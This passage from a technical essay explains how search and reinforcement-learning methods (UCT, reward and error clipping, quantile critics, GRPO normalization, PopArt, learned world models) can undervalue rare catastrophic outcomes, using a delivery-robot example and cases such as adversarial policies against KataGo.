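Coquelin and Munos give a safer version of UCT with much larger exploration terms. For a tree 20 steps deep, the exploration multiplier at the top is about 77 million, so the planner tries all its actions almost equally for a very long time. The extra exploration matters more in a game, where the sequence the search misses may be the opponent's winning line. It hardly seems worthwhile in their example, where UCT's mistake reduces the reward by only 0.05 per run.

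Ramanujan and colleagues studied this danger in chess. They call a move a trap if it gives the opponent a fairly short, guaranteed way to win, and a soft trap if it guarantees the opponent a large advantage instead. Traps are a particular problem for UCT because it averages over the opponent's replies. Suppose 29 replies are harmless and worth 1 to the player, and one wins for the opponent and is worth −1. An even average values the move at 0.93, but its true value against a competent opponent is −1. UCT shifts its visits toward the winning reply only after it has searched enough of the follow-up for that reply to score well for the opponent.

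The traditional alternative is minimax search, which examines every reply to a fixed depth and assumes the opponent will choose the best one. In 26 of 50 grandmaster games, Ramanujan and colleagues found at least one position where a two-turn and an eight-turn minimax search disagreed substantially about the value of the best move. Even with a good chess evaluation function and 50,000 iterations, UCT played only about as well as minimax looking two turns ahead.

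More search usually helps, but *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) describes games in which it makes decisions worse. In these artificial two-player games, a player in a winning position always has one correct move, and each other move loses with a probability called the critical rate. When that rate was 1, UCT chose correct moves less often as its search budget grew, whatever the other settings. At 0.9, this happened mainly when players had many moves to choose from and UCT explored a lot. At 0.5, the effect almost disappeared.

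Averaging is again the cause. Deep in the tree, good and bad first moves lead to similar proportions of winning positions, so their averages converge. Coquelin and Munos recommend more exploration for their problem, but it makes this problem worse. Nguyen and Ramanujan demonstrated the effect only in artificial games, although 40–50% of the chess positions they sampled had critical rates above 0.9. They advise users to plot decision quality against search budget before relying on a planner. This is easy in any simulator where the right answer is known for some test cases.

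### An opponent's move is not a chance event

The best-known case of a search program missing an unlikely move is the fourth game between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016. Lee's move 78 turned the game in his favor, and he won. Google wrote afterward that the move had "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played". People often repeat a figure of less than 1 in 10,000. That figure appears in a discussion among Go players, *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, where one of them attributes it to an interview with Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind.

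AlphaGo used a policy network to predict likely moves and searched those moves more. If it had divided its visits strictly in proportion to the predictions, Lee's move 78, predicted at 1 in 10,000, would have received about ten of 100,000 visits to the position before it. One player in the discussion suggests that AlphaGo therefore had little analysis to build on when Lee played the move.

That can be only part of the explanation. Google gives the same 1-in-10,000 figure for move 37 in the second game, which AlphaGo played itself, so a low prediction doesn't stop the search from finding a move. AlphaGo also misjudged the position after Lee had played move 78, when it no longer had to predict that move. NPR (2016) quoted Hassabis as saying that AlphaGo's mistake was its reply, move 79, when the network that estimates its chance of winning still showed about 70%. The estimate didn't fall sharply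 until move 87.

A search tree should treat chance events and an opponent's moves differently. A gust of wind with a probability of 1 in 10,000 should have a weight of 1/10,000 in the average, but an opponent's winning move should count in full even if a typical player would find it only once in 10,000 games, because a strong opponent may well find it. The same distinction applies to the shortcut. If the 1-in-1,000 collisions come from inattentive pedestrians, the robot should average over them, but the historical frequency is a poor guide to the risk if someone wants to stage a collision for the insurance money.

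### Beating superhuman Go programs

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, deliberately looked for such moves against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by playing against itself. They trained an adversary on games against a frozen copy of KataGo, and the adversary used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The training took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the adversary won more than 97% of games against a version that searched enough to be superhuman.

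The adversary plays Go poorly enough to lose to amateurs. It beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones, which the adversary surrounds and captures while KataGo evaluates the ring as safe. Such rings are rare when KataGo plays itself, so it trains on few of them. But an opponent who tries to create one almost always can, and human experts have learned to do so without a computer's help.

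Extra search helps much more against some attacks than others. About 64 visits per move, each one simulated pass through the search tree, are enough for superhuman play.

| Version of KataGo under attack | Attacker's win rate with less search | With more search |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 network | 97% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million visits |
| December 2023 network, trained on ring positions | 65% at 4,096 visits | 27% at 65,536 visits |
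| Network after nine rounds of training against adversaries | 81% at 512 visits | 4% at 4,096 visits |

The first row comes from Wang and colleagues and from *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), the second from *Beyond the Board* and the third from *Iterated adversarial training*. The attack in the last row seems to work because the search uses too few visits, but that doesn't seem to explain the attack in the first row, since KataGo still loses most of its games with 10 million visits.

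Tseng and colleagues tested three defenses. The first, which KataGo's developer had already adopted, starts a small share of training games from positions containing rings. This reduced the original adversary's win rate to 0%, but training that adversary further, with 8% of the computing power used for the defense, raised it to 92%. The second defense alternates between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. After nine rounds, the final adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. The third replaces KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which also lost to ring attacks. Because changing the network did not remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that learning only from self-play causes it.

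Testing a defense against the attack it was trained on gives little evidence of how it will handle a new one. An auditor should train a new adversary against the finished agent and report how much computing power that took.

The weakness seems to have persisted. The KataGo project reported in September 2026 that its training run now uses transformer models, but the earlier result gives little reason to expect that this change alone will help. In August 2026 the Chinese champion Ke Jie said that people could beat top Go programs by playing deliberately chaotic moves, even after giving the program a head start of nine stones, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). In ordinary play, the programs are stronger. When the leading Korean player Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo that July, he had a two-stone head start and KataGo had only 20 seconds a move, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*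 (2026).

A program can solve small enough problems without sampling. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) examines programs that prove whether a group of stones can survive. The proof is a tree with an answer to every reply that could matter, and the solver leaves out only moves outside the zone that affects the result. This pruning introduces no error, but it works only on local problems, and a whole game of Go is far too large.

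## Checking whether a rare large penalty survives the learning rule

Even if the search reaches the shortcut often enough and the simulator leaves nothing out, so that the robot encounters a collision on about 1 trip in 1,000, the robot can still learn the wrong value for the shortcut. Most reinforcement learning programs limit or rescale large numbers somewhere between the reward and the resulting change to the agent's neural network, which shrinks a penalty as large as 10,000. For each of these methods, an auditor can calculate the value the robot would learn for the shortcut and compare it with the true value of −9.001.

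### Clipped rewards

Reward clipping became common with DQN, a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari video games by using a neural network to estimate the return of each action. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) explains that because scores differ greatly from game to game, the programmers set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training. This let them use the same learning rate, the setting that controls how much each update changes the network, for all the games. They accepted that the agent could no longer tell a large reward from a small one.

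Later programs usually clip rewards to the range from −1 to 1, which gives the shortcut the value of 0.998 worked out earlier. In general the value is 1 − 2p, where p is the probability of a collision, so the robot would avoid the shortcut only if more than half of all trips ended in one. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) points out that clipping typically makes an Atari agent optimize how often it gets rewards instead of their sum. For example, eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can earn 1,600 points, which DQN counts as 1.

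Reward clipping works well on Atari, which is probably why it lasted. Many Atari games suit an agent that collects many rewards regardless of their size. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) compared several ways of handling reward sizes and got the highest mean score with clipping, but half of the agent's outputs used clipped rewards under every method, so the comparison didn't fully isolate the effect of clipping.

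Atari agents often have a second safeguard. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a heuristic that treats losing a life as the end of the run, so an agent that makes a fatal mistake loses all its later rewards. This wouldn't help the robot, because the slow route earns 0 and the robot can earn later rewards only by taking the shortcut again.

### Clipped errors

The critic is the part of an agent that estimates values. After each trip, it compares the return R with its current estimate Q and moves Q slightly toward R. Over many trips, Q settles at the average return. But DQN clips the error R − Q to between −1 and 1, and many later programs do the same with the Huber loss, where an error beyond a threshold moves Q no further than an error at the threshold.

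With a threshold of 1, a safe trip pulls the estimate up by 1 − Q, and a collision pulls it down by exactly 1. The estimate settles where the two pulls balance:

$$(1-p)(1-Q) = p \quad\Rightarrow\quad Q = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p} \approx 0.999$$

The formula no longer contains the size of the penalty, so a collision penalty of 10 and one of 10 million give the same value. The formula holds up to p = 0.5, where Q reaches 0. Beyond that point the estimate falls to almost −10,000, so this critic behaves rather like one that learns the median return. Clipping the rewards as well makes no difference, since a collision's error would then be about −2, which the error clip cuts to −1.

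Raising the threshold to κ changes the value to 1 − κp/(1 − p). A threshold of 100 gives 0.90, and the shortcut's value is negative only when κ is above 999.

Gradient clipping, which limits the size of the whole update to the network, can have the same effect. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) lists it among common practices. For a critic with one adjustable number and one trip per update, it is equivalent to clipping the error. With larger batches, a collision also reduces the effect of the other trips in its batch, because the program scales all of them down together.

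### Critics that store quantiles

A critic that learns a distribution of possible returns instead of a single average can still miss a rare disaster. QR-DQN (Dabney et al., 2018) represents the distribution with N quantiles and averages them to get the action's value. The quantile at level τ is the return that separates the worst fraction τ of outcomes from the rest. The levels are 1/(2N), 3/(2N), 5/(2N) and so on, so the lowest quantile reflects a collision only if the collision's probability p is greater than 1/(2N).

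With the usual N of 200, the cutoff is 0.0025. The shortcut's collision probability is 0.001, so all 200 quantiles settle at 1 and so does the value. (QR-DQN is often combined with a Huber threshold of 1, which blurs the cutoff slightly. The lowest quantile then settles at about 0.60 and the average at 0.994.)

The cutoff applies at every step, because each state's quantiles are computed from those of the next state. If a route has 100 steps and each carries a 0.002 chance of a collision, the total risk is 18%, but the critic drops the risk at each step and values the route as if it were safe.

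Above the cutoff, the critic can exaggerate the danger. If p were 0.003, one of the 200 quantiles would drop to −10,000, and the critic would estimate the value as −49 when the true value is −29. With N = 1,000, the critic gives the original shortcut its exact value, −9.001. Anyone using a quantile critic with an objective that focuses on the worst outcomes, such as CVaR, should check the cutoff first, because the objective can't weight a collision that no quantile represents.

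### The largest possible normalized advantage

Policies can lose the penalty as well. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for training language models, samples a group of G attempts at the same task and computes each attempt's advantage as

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{s}$$

where R̄ is the group's average reward and s is its standard deviation. Dividing by s puts a ceiling on every advantage. The advantages in a group sum to 0 and their squares sum to G. If one of them equals a, the other G − 1 must sum to −a, and their squares sum to at least a²/(G − 1). Therefore

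$$a^2 + \frac{a^2}{G-1} \le G \quad\Rightarrow\quad |a| \le \sqrt{G-1}$$

In a group of eight, an advantage can be at most √7, or about 2.65, in magnitude. If seven attempts earn the same reward and the eighth has a collision, the eighth attempt's advantage is −2.65 whether the collision penalty is 10 or 10,000. The other seven each get +0.38.

*Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proves this ceiling and shows that an extreme reward also nearly erases the differences among the other attempts' advantages. In a group with no collisions, a safe shortcut attempt and a slow one might have advantages of +1 and −1. Adding one collision shrinks the gap between them to about 0.0003. The paper proposes limiting the influence of extreme rewards even further, which makes sense if they come from a faulty scoring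 program but would be the wrong fix for a real collision.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that, in a group of two, normalization keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards. If one attempt takes the shortcut and the other takes the slow route, the shortcut's advantage is +1 in 999 groups out of 1,000 and −1 in the remaining one. Its average advantage is 0.998, the same as with reward clipping.

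Changing the size of the penalty hardly helps. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) show that when k of G rewards are 1 and the rest are 0, each success has an advantage of √((G−k)/k) and each failure has an advantage of −√(k/(G−k)). Multiplying all the rewards by a constant doesn't change these values. Raising a collision penalty from 10,000 to 100,000 therefore produces almost exactly the same updates.

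In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained language-model agents on text-based household tasks and gave them a small extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed the task, the extra reward supplied most of the variation in reward, and normalizing by the standard deviation scaled that variation up to full size. With coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 for the extra reward, the advantages all reached about 7 to 9, and the agents ended up completing 1% of tasks or fewer. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored ordinary performance.

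The experiment also shows why an auditor should read the code. The groups had four attempts each, which would limit advantages to 1.5, yet Wang measured values several times larger. The program was pooling every step of every attempt, up to 200 numbers in all, which raised the limit to about 14. (These limits are (n−1)/√n instead of √(n−1) because the program used the sample standard deviation, which divides by n − 1. For a group of eight, that version gives 2.47.)

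### Four shortcut attempts and four slow ones

Whether the robot will choose wrongly depends on the average of the updates over all the groups it might draw. A ceiling on a single advantage isn't enough to show that it will, since collisions still count against the shortcut.

This example uses a group of four shortcut attempts and four slow ones, with a collision penalty so large that its exact size no longer matters (10,000 is already enough). It assumes that collisions are independent and leaves out GRPO's penalty for moving away from the original policy (the KL term) and its limit on how far one batch can change an action's probability (ratio clipping). The sum of the four shortcut advantages then determines whether the update makes the shortcut more or less likely. That sum is +4 if no shortcut attempt collides and −4√(k/(8−k)) if k ≥ 1 of them do.

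| Collisions in the group | Sum of shortcut advantages | Chance if p = 0.001 | Chance if p = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +4.00 | 99.6% | 31.6% |
| 1 | −1.51 | 0.4% | 42.2% |
| 2 | −2.31 | under 0.001% | 21.1% |
| 3 | −3.10 | under 0.001% | 4.7% |
| 4 | −4.00 | under 0.001% | 0.4% |

With p = 0.001, the average sum is +3.98, nearly what it would be without collisions. The average turns negative only when p exceeds about 0.248, so the expected update favors the shortcut unless about a quarter of trips or more end in a collision. The shortcut is actually worth taking only when fewer than about one trip in 10,000 ends in a collision.

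A group without a collision has a small standard deviation, which enlarges its push toward the shortcut, while a group with a collision has a huge one, which shrinks its push away. More training doesn't help, because the average update still favors the shortcut. Other mixes of the two routes in a group of eight give thresholds between about 22% and 50%. With 32 attempts at each route, the threshold falls to about 6%, which is still far too high.

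Calculations like this can predict what real training does. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* calculated how normalization would change the mix of answers a model settles on when it gets a bonus for diversity. The predicted shift was as large as 0.19, and a trained 9-billion-parameter model came within 0.01 of the prediction for groups of four and eight. The task was quite different from the shortcut, so the result supports the method more than the particular threshold.

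Ratio clipping probably wouldn't help the robot learn more from a rare collision. It has no effect on the first update from a batch. According to Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, clipping prevents later updates from further lowering the probability of a bad action once that probability has fallen far enough. This limits how much the robot can learn from any one collision.

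### When a larger batch is enough

Many programs normalize advantages over a whole batch. This causes the same problem as before, because it divides advantages in batches with collisions by a much larger number than advantages in batches without them. Within a single batch, dividing by one positive number doesn't change the direction of the update.

If nearly every batch contains a collision, the divisor stays fairly steady and the problem fades. Suppose half of the trips in a batch take the shortcut and each advantage is the return minus the batch average. The expected update then has the correct sign only if the batch contains more than about 7,700 trips, enough for nearly four collisions on average. A batch of 2,048 trips would usually contain zero to two collisions, and its expected update would still favor the shortcut. An auditor can check this quickly by counting the batches without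 a collision.

### When normalization enlarges rare failures

For ordinary pass-or-fail tasks, group normalization can make rare failures count for more. As a model gets better at a task, the advantages of its successes shrink toward 0, and those of its remaining failures become large and negative. In a group of 64 with a single failure, the failure has an advantage of −7.94 and each success has +0.13. Zhou and colleagues saw this pattern, which they call "advantage contraction", when they trained a small model on mathematics problems.

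That is useful for a robot whose failures are all about equally bad. But the enlargement depends only on how rare a failure is within its group, so it is the same for a scratched parcel as for an equally rare injury to a pedestrian.

The robot also can't learn to leave the shortcut from a group in which every attempt takes it. The advantages still sum to 0, so the −2.65 from the collision and the seven advantages of +0.38 cancel out in their effect on the choice of route. The robot can still learn how the colliding attempt differed from the others, for instance that it drove faster.

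When all the attempts in a group earn the same reward, some engineers add artificial failures to get a learning signal. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) calculates that adding one failure to eight successes gives each success an advantage of +0.33. Adding more failures raises the advantage further, but according to the paper, larger advantages don't lead to better performance. Adding failures would make matters worse for the robot, because all the attempts being reinforced are shortcut trips.

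*Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction* (2026) describes a method that deliberately gives some failures less weight when training data come partly from sources other than the current policy. When the current policy would rarely choose an action, the method reduces the action's weight if it fails but keeps its weight if it succeeds. This filters out noise from actions the agent has already rejected. But if the robot has learned to avoid the shortcut and still trains on logs from other robots that use it, the method would keep the weight of the 999 successful trips and reduce the weight of the collision. This could draw the robot back to the shortcut.

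### A correct average can still be mostly noise

If an engineer removes all the clipping and normalization, the expected update has the right sign, but the training signal is as noisy as Liu and Feng warned. The four shortcut advantages sum to +2 in about 249 of every 250 groups of eight, and to about −5,000 in the remaining group.

The signal-to-noise ratio measures how serious this is. Let X be a collision's contribution to the update in some direction, which is 0 on every trip without a collision, and let C stand for the event of a collision. The size of the average contribution, divided by its root mean square, is

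$$\frac{|E[X]|}{\sqrt{E[X^2]}} = \sqrt{p}\,\frac{|E[X \mid C]|}{\sqrt{E[X^2 \mid C]}} \le \sqrt{p}$$

For the shortcut, the signal-to-noise ratio is at most 0.032. Averaging over n trips multiplies the ratio by √n, so the signal is no larger than the noise until the robot has made about 1,000 trips. Raising the penalty doesn't help, because it increases the signal and the noise by the same factor.

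Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, derive this limit for language models that rarely solve a problem, and conclude that even learning whether to move forward or backward along a single direction takes on the order of 1/p attempts. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) finds the same pattern when a reward requires n separate successes, each with probability p. The ratio then shrinks in proportion to p^(n/2), so an accident that needs three independent mishaps, each with a probability of 0.1, is about as hard to learn from as the original collision.

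*RAGEN-2* (2026) gives a related limit for a group of G attempts. The signal-to-noise ratio is at most √G times the spread of rewards divided by the noise in them, so quadrupling the group size only doubles the limit. Sampling collisions more often, and correcting for the oversampling, addresses the problem more directly.

### What the alternatives cost

Engineers use these devices to keep training stable. Van Hasselt and colleagues show that in an ordinary network with a squared-error loss, doubling the returns doubles the updates to the last layer and quadruples those to the layers below it. By the same reasoning, returns 10,000 times as large would make the lower layers' updates 100 million times as large, and one such update could wipe out much of what the network has learned. A replacement therefore has to keep training stable without making a collision look minor.

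**Unnormalized advantages.** The simplest change is to subtract the group average without dividing by the group's standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies this as the key difference between GRPO and its variant Dr. GRPO. The expected sum of the shortcut advantages in the eight-attempt group becomes −18, so the robot learns to avoid the shortcut. But when a collision occurs, its advantage is about −8,750. The engineer can lower the learning rate to compensate, but the robot then learns very slowly from ordinary trips.

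Gradient clipping can undo the change without anyone noticing. If each update uses one group, a group with a collision must be able to move the policy about 250 times as far as an ordinary group to offset all the groups without a collision. If clipping limits it to less than that, the policy returns to the wrong choice.

The evidence from language models is mixed. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that not dividing by the standard deviation improved both quality and diversity when a noisy learned model supplied the rewards, but made little difference when the rewards were sparse and noise-free. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reported better results on film recommendations when dividing by each group's own standard deviation than when dividing by the whole batch's. Neither experiment included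 a rare reward thousands of times larger than the rest.

PopArt, a method by van Hasselt and colleagues, uses running averages to rescale the critic's targets to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Whenever the scale changes, it adjusts the last layer so that the critic's estimates in the original units stay the same. Because PopArt doesn't clip the targets, the correct value of the shortcut remains −9.001.

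The new scale requires a more precise critic. The standard deviation of the shortcut's returns is about 316, so after rescaling a collision is −31.6, a safe trip is +0.03, and the two routes differ by only 0.028. A critic with an error of 0.03, which would be excellent in most applications, could still rank the wrong route higher.

PopArt also limits the size of rescaled targets. If β is the weight of the newest return in the running averages, no target can exceed √((1−β)/β) after rescaling, whatever the data. With β = 0.0001 the limit is about 100, which is more than enough for the collision. With β = 0.01 it is about 10, and the scale would swing from about 1,000 just after a collision to about 7 after a thousand safe trips, so the lower layers would learn mostly from the safe trips.

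**Compressing large values.** Another approach squeezes returns through a function that grows slowly. *Jointly Pre-training with Supervised, Autoencoder, and Value Losses for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the usual one, which Pohlen and colleagues proposed in 2018:

$$h(z) = \mathrm{sign}(z)\left(\sqrt{|z|+1}-1\right) + \varepsilon z$$

By 2021 this function had become the main way to handle unclipped rewards on Atari, according to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), and Agent57, then the strongest Atari agent, used it. The function keeps large rewards distinct from small ones and gives correct values when outcomes are certain. When they are uncertain, the critic averages the compressed returns, which gives a different result from compressing the average return. With ε = 0.01, a collision compresses to about −199 and a safe trip to 0.42.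 The average converts back to +0.49, so the robot takes the shortcut. The robot would avoid the shortcut only if the penalty exceeded about 26,000, compared with 999 without compression.

DreamerV3 (Hafner et al., 2023), an agent that learns from imagined experience in a world model, can avoid this error. Its critic assigns probabilities to 255 possible returns, which are close together near 0 and far apart at the extremes. If the probabilities are right, averaging the returns in their original units, weighted by probability, gives −9.001. Averaging them on DreamerV3's logarithmic scale and then converting back would give 0.98. Even with the correct averaging, underestimating the probability of a collision by 0.0009 is enough to change the decision.

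When it updates the policy, DreamerV3 divides returns by the gap between their 5th and 95th percentiles, or by 1 if that gap is less than 1. Collisions on 0.1% of trips don't affect those percentiles, so the scale stays at 1 and a collision keeps its full size relative to other outcomes. This preserves the correct choice but leaves the original problem of very large, infrequent updates. The policy can learn from a collision only if the world model can generate one.

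The agent can also use one critic to estimate the reward and another to estimate the probability of a collision, so neither has to handle a number as large as 10,000. The agent then combines the estimates as 0.999 − 10,000 × 0.001 = −9.001, or it maximizes reward subject to a limit on the collision rate, which is often easier to defend than a numerical penalty for an injury.

Training the second critic to distinguish a probability of 0.001 from one of 0.0001 still takes thousands of trips. If the program combines the two parts before normalizing, the penalty shrinks as before. Normalizing each part separately lets the coefficient affect the update again but changes its meaning. In the eight-attempt group, the collision part would need a weight above about 660 for the expected update to favor the slow route.

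### Testing the whole program

These calculations treat one device at a time, but a real program may contain several. The optimizer, which turns gradients into changes to the network, can also limit the effect of a sudden large loss. Adam, the most widely used optimizer, does this by dividing each change by a running measure of recent gradient sizes.

An engineer can test the whole program at once by feeding it an artificial batch with one collision, varying the collision penalty from 10 to 100,000, and recording how much the network changes after the optimizer step. If the change stops growing at some point, the program effectively caps the penalty, even if nobody set a cap.

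A second test trains the agent on artificial trips with a known collision rate and checks which route it chooses. The test has to use the real collision probability, or at least one on the same side of every cutoff in the program. Making collisions ten times as common and the penalty a tenth as large would speed up the test and keep the shortcut's true value at about −9. But a quantile critic with 200 quantiles would pass that version and still miss the original collision, because its cutoff lies between the original probability of 0.001 and the test's 0.01.

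## Checking a learned world model for missing transitions

The checks so far assume that the robot's simulator can produce a collision. An engineer can build collisions into a hand-written simulator, but a learned world model has to learn them from data.

### How engineers fit a world model

In a small problem, the model is a table of transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the state that followed. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the usual method, which is to count how often each next state s′ followed action a in state s and divide by the number of tries:

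$$\hat p(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{N(s,a,s')}{N(s,a)}$$

This is the maximum-likelihood estimate, meaning the probabilities that make the recorded data most likely. A next state that never occurs in the data has a count of 0, so its estimated probability is exactly 0.

Suppose the robot makes 1,000 real trips through the shortcut and fits a tabular model to them. The chance that none of the trips contains a collision is 37%. In that case the model has no collisions either, and the shortcut's estimated value will be 1 even after a million imagined rollouts. If the data contain two collisions, a million rollouts will give a precise estimate of a collision rate that is twice too high. Imagined rollouts reduce the error from sampling the model but not the error in the model itself, so the n in the miss probability is the number of real transitions.

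Larger problems need a neural network. Engineers adjust its parameters to maximize the total log probability of the recorded transitions, and then train the policy on the model's samples as if they were real, as *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains. A network that outputs probabilities usually gives an unseen collision a small positive one. How small depends on what the network learned from other situations. If the robot has recorded collisions in similar alleys, the number may be sensible. If it has never recorded one anywhere, the number is close to arbitrary. (Language models can also serve as world models, by predicting an action's consequences in words.)

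A network can also be too optimistic about places the robot has seldom visited. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *DEEP SPI*, give an example in which the data-collecting policy almost never takes one action. The region that action leads to has almost no effect on the training loss, so the model can assign it a reward of 20 when the true reward is negative. The best policy according to the model then goes straight to that region. Their remedy limits how far each update can change the policy, so that no action's probability can double before the agent collects new data. This helps with actions the robot has rarely tried, but not when the robot takes the shortcut every day and the rare bad outcome hasn't happened yet.

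### Losing transitions that are in the data

Many models predict a single next state. When trained on squared error, such a model predicts the average of the possible next states, according to *Learning Multimodal Transition Dynamics for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2017). If pedestrians step left half the time and right half the time, the model predicts that a pedestrian will end up in the middle, which never happens.

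For the shortcut, the average next state is 99.9% safe arrival and 0.1% wreck. A program that applies the penalty only if the robot appears damaged in this average state will never apply it. But if the model predicts the reward directly, the average is −9.001, which is correct. An auditor should therefore check whether the agent predicts its rewards directly or computes them from predicted states.

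A model that can represent both outcomes may still underestimate the probability of the rare one, because training minimizes the average error. Suppose the model puts the probability of a collision at 0.00005, a twentieth of the true figure. The shortcut then seems worth about +0.5, and the robot takes it. The average log loss per transition is only about 0.002 higher than with the correct probability, a difference that is easy to overlook in a model that predicts whole video frames.

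The log loss is much more informative when computed only on collisions. Mourtada (2025), in *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy*, notes that a related error measure becomes infinite if a model gives zero probability to a possible outcome. An easy test is to set aside some recorded collisions before training and compute the log loss on those alone.

### Estimating the probability of what the data lack

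The Good–Turing estimate can be used on a world model's training data, as it can on a failure log. If an engineer sorts 10,000 transitions into types of outcome and 40 types appear exactly once, the estimated total probability of all unseen types is 40/10,000, or 0.4%.

To see why, set aside one transition and check whether its type appears among the other 9,999. If it doesn't, that transition would have been a surprise. Doing this for every transition gives exactly 40 surprises, because removing one example makes a type disappear only if there was just one. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, state the underlying identity:

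$$E[G_n]=\sum_x p(x)\,(1-p(x))^{n-1}=E[M_{n-1}]$$

Here G is the estimate, M is the true unseen probability, and the subscripts give the number of transitions. On average, the estimate from 10,000 transitions equals the unseen probability after 9,999.

The estimate doesn't show what the unseen outcomes are. The shortcut would be worth about −39 if the missing 0.4% were all collisions, but about 1 if it were all harmless delays.

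The Good–Turing estimate is also a poor guide to a single rare event. Suppose a collision has a probability of 0.001 per trip and all other outcomes are common. If 1,000 trips include no collisions, no type has appeared exactly once, so the estimate is 0 although the unseen probability is 0.001. If they include one collision, the estimate is 0.001 although nothing is left unseen. These errors cancel only on average. Mossel and Ohannessian proved that no estimator can achieve a small percentage error for every distribution, even with unlimited data. Good–Turing does achieve it when the distribution has a heavy enough tail, so it suits problems with many different rare outcomes. For one kind of collision, the rule of three is more useful.

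Like the rule of three, the estimate assumes independence, but consecutive moments in a robot's log are not independent. At ten frames per second, a three-second near miss fills 30 frames, so its type is not counted among those seen exactly once, and the estimate comes out too low. In *Just Wing It*, Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024) analyze a process that usually stays in its current state and has far more possible states than the log has entries. If the process redraws its state on one step in ten, the estimate averages at most 10%, although at least 75% of the probability is unseen. Their correction sets aside each entry and its neighbors, then checks whether that entry's type appears in the rest of the log. A simpler remedy is to count each separate incident once and divide by the number of independent trips.

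The estimate also depends on how the engineer defines the types of transition. If the engineer records exact positions, nearly every transition is unique and the estimate approaches 100%. If the only types are "moved" and "stopped", the estimate will probably be 0. The types should distinguish outcomes that would change the robot's decision. If the robot starts driving at night, it needs a new estimate as well as a new test.

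### What a Dirichlet prior adds

To stop a table from ruling out unseen outcomes, engineers can use a Dirichlet prior, which adds an imaginary count α to each real count:

$$\hat p(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{N(s,a,s')+\alpha(s')}{N(s,a)+\sum_x \alpha(x)}$$

Setting every α to 1 is a common choice when nothing better is known, according to *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026). With this choice, after 1,000 trips without a collision, the robot estimates the probability of a collision at 1/1,002 and the value of the shortcut at about −9.

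That is almost exactly right, but only by luck, since the formula would give the same answer for a perfectly safe route. With no collisions in the data, the robot takes the slow route if α is above about 0.1 and the shortcut if it is below. As with the imaging dye, it is better to base α on evidence, such as the accident record of similar robots.

The estimate also depends on how many outcomes the engineer lists. If the list has 100 outcomes with an α of 1 each, and all 1,000 trips ended in the same one, the other 99 get a combined probability of 9%. An outcome with an α of 0 keeps a probability of exactly 0 until it occurs, as in the model used by *OPSRL-SSP* (2026), so a prior doesn't help with accidents nobody thought to list. The standard prior also makes what *Near-Optimal BRL using Optimistic Local Transitions* (2012) calls a strong assumption, that every combination of state and action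 is unrelated to the others. Ten collisions at one corner wouldn't raise the estimated chance of a collision at another, identical corner.

R-MAX, an exploration method described in the 2022 survey, assumes that any action tried too few times earns the maximum reward. This leads the agent to try unfamiliar actions, which is useful in a simulator but can be dangerous on a street.

### Models that miss the moments that matter

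Liu and Tang (2026), in *Events, Not Pixels*, tested where world models go wrong when they predict the return in Atari games. Each model predicted the next 60 steps from some real frames and a recorded series of actions. Liu and Tang then replaced some of the predicted transitions with the real ones and measured how much of the error in the return this removed. They compared replacing events, meaning steps where the player earned a reward or the game ended (plus one step on either side), with replacing an equal number of other transitions.

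| Transitions replaced | Median share of return error removed |
|---|---|
| Events | 70% |
| Chosen at random | 17% |
| Largest pixel error | 15% |

Replacing events worked better than replacing random transitions in 39 of 44 combinations of model and game. The images at events were, if anything, slightly more accurate than the rest, so an auditor who judges a model by how realistic its video looks would miss the problem. The problem also led the models to choose worse plans. When they chose among eight plans, replacing the events reduced the median loss due to bad choices from 0.565 to 0.141 on a normalized scale.

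In Freeway, a game about crossing a road, a deterministic model reproduced 9% of the rewards at the right step and only 15% within eight steps of it, so most of the missing rewards were absent, not mistimed. A diffusion model, which generates each image from random noise, reproduced 94% after training on the same data. The diffusion model's network reproduced 95% when trained to make a single prediction instead, so the type of network mattered more here than the randomness. Averaging over possible futures probably does more damage when outcomes are really uncertain, as with the shortcut.
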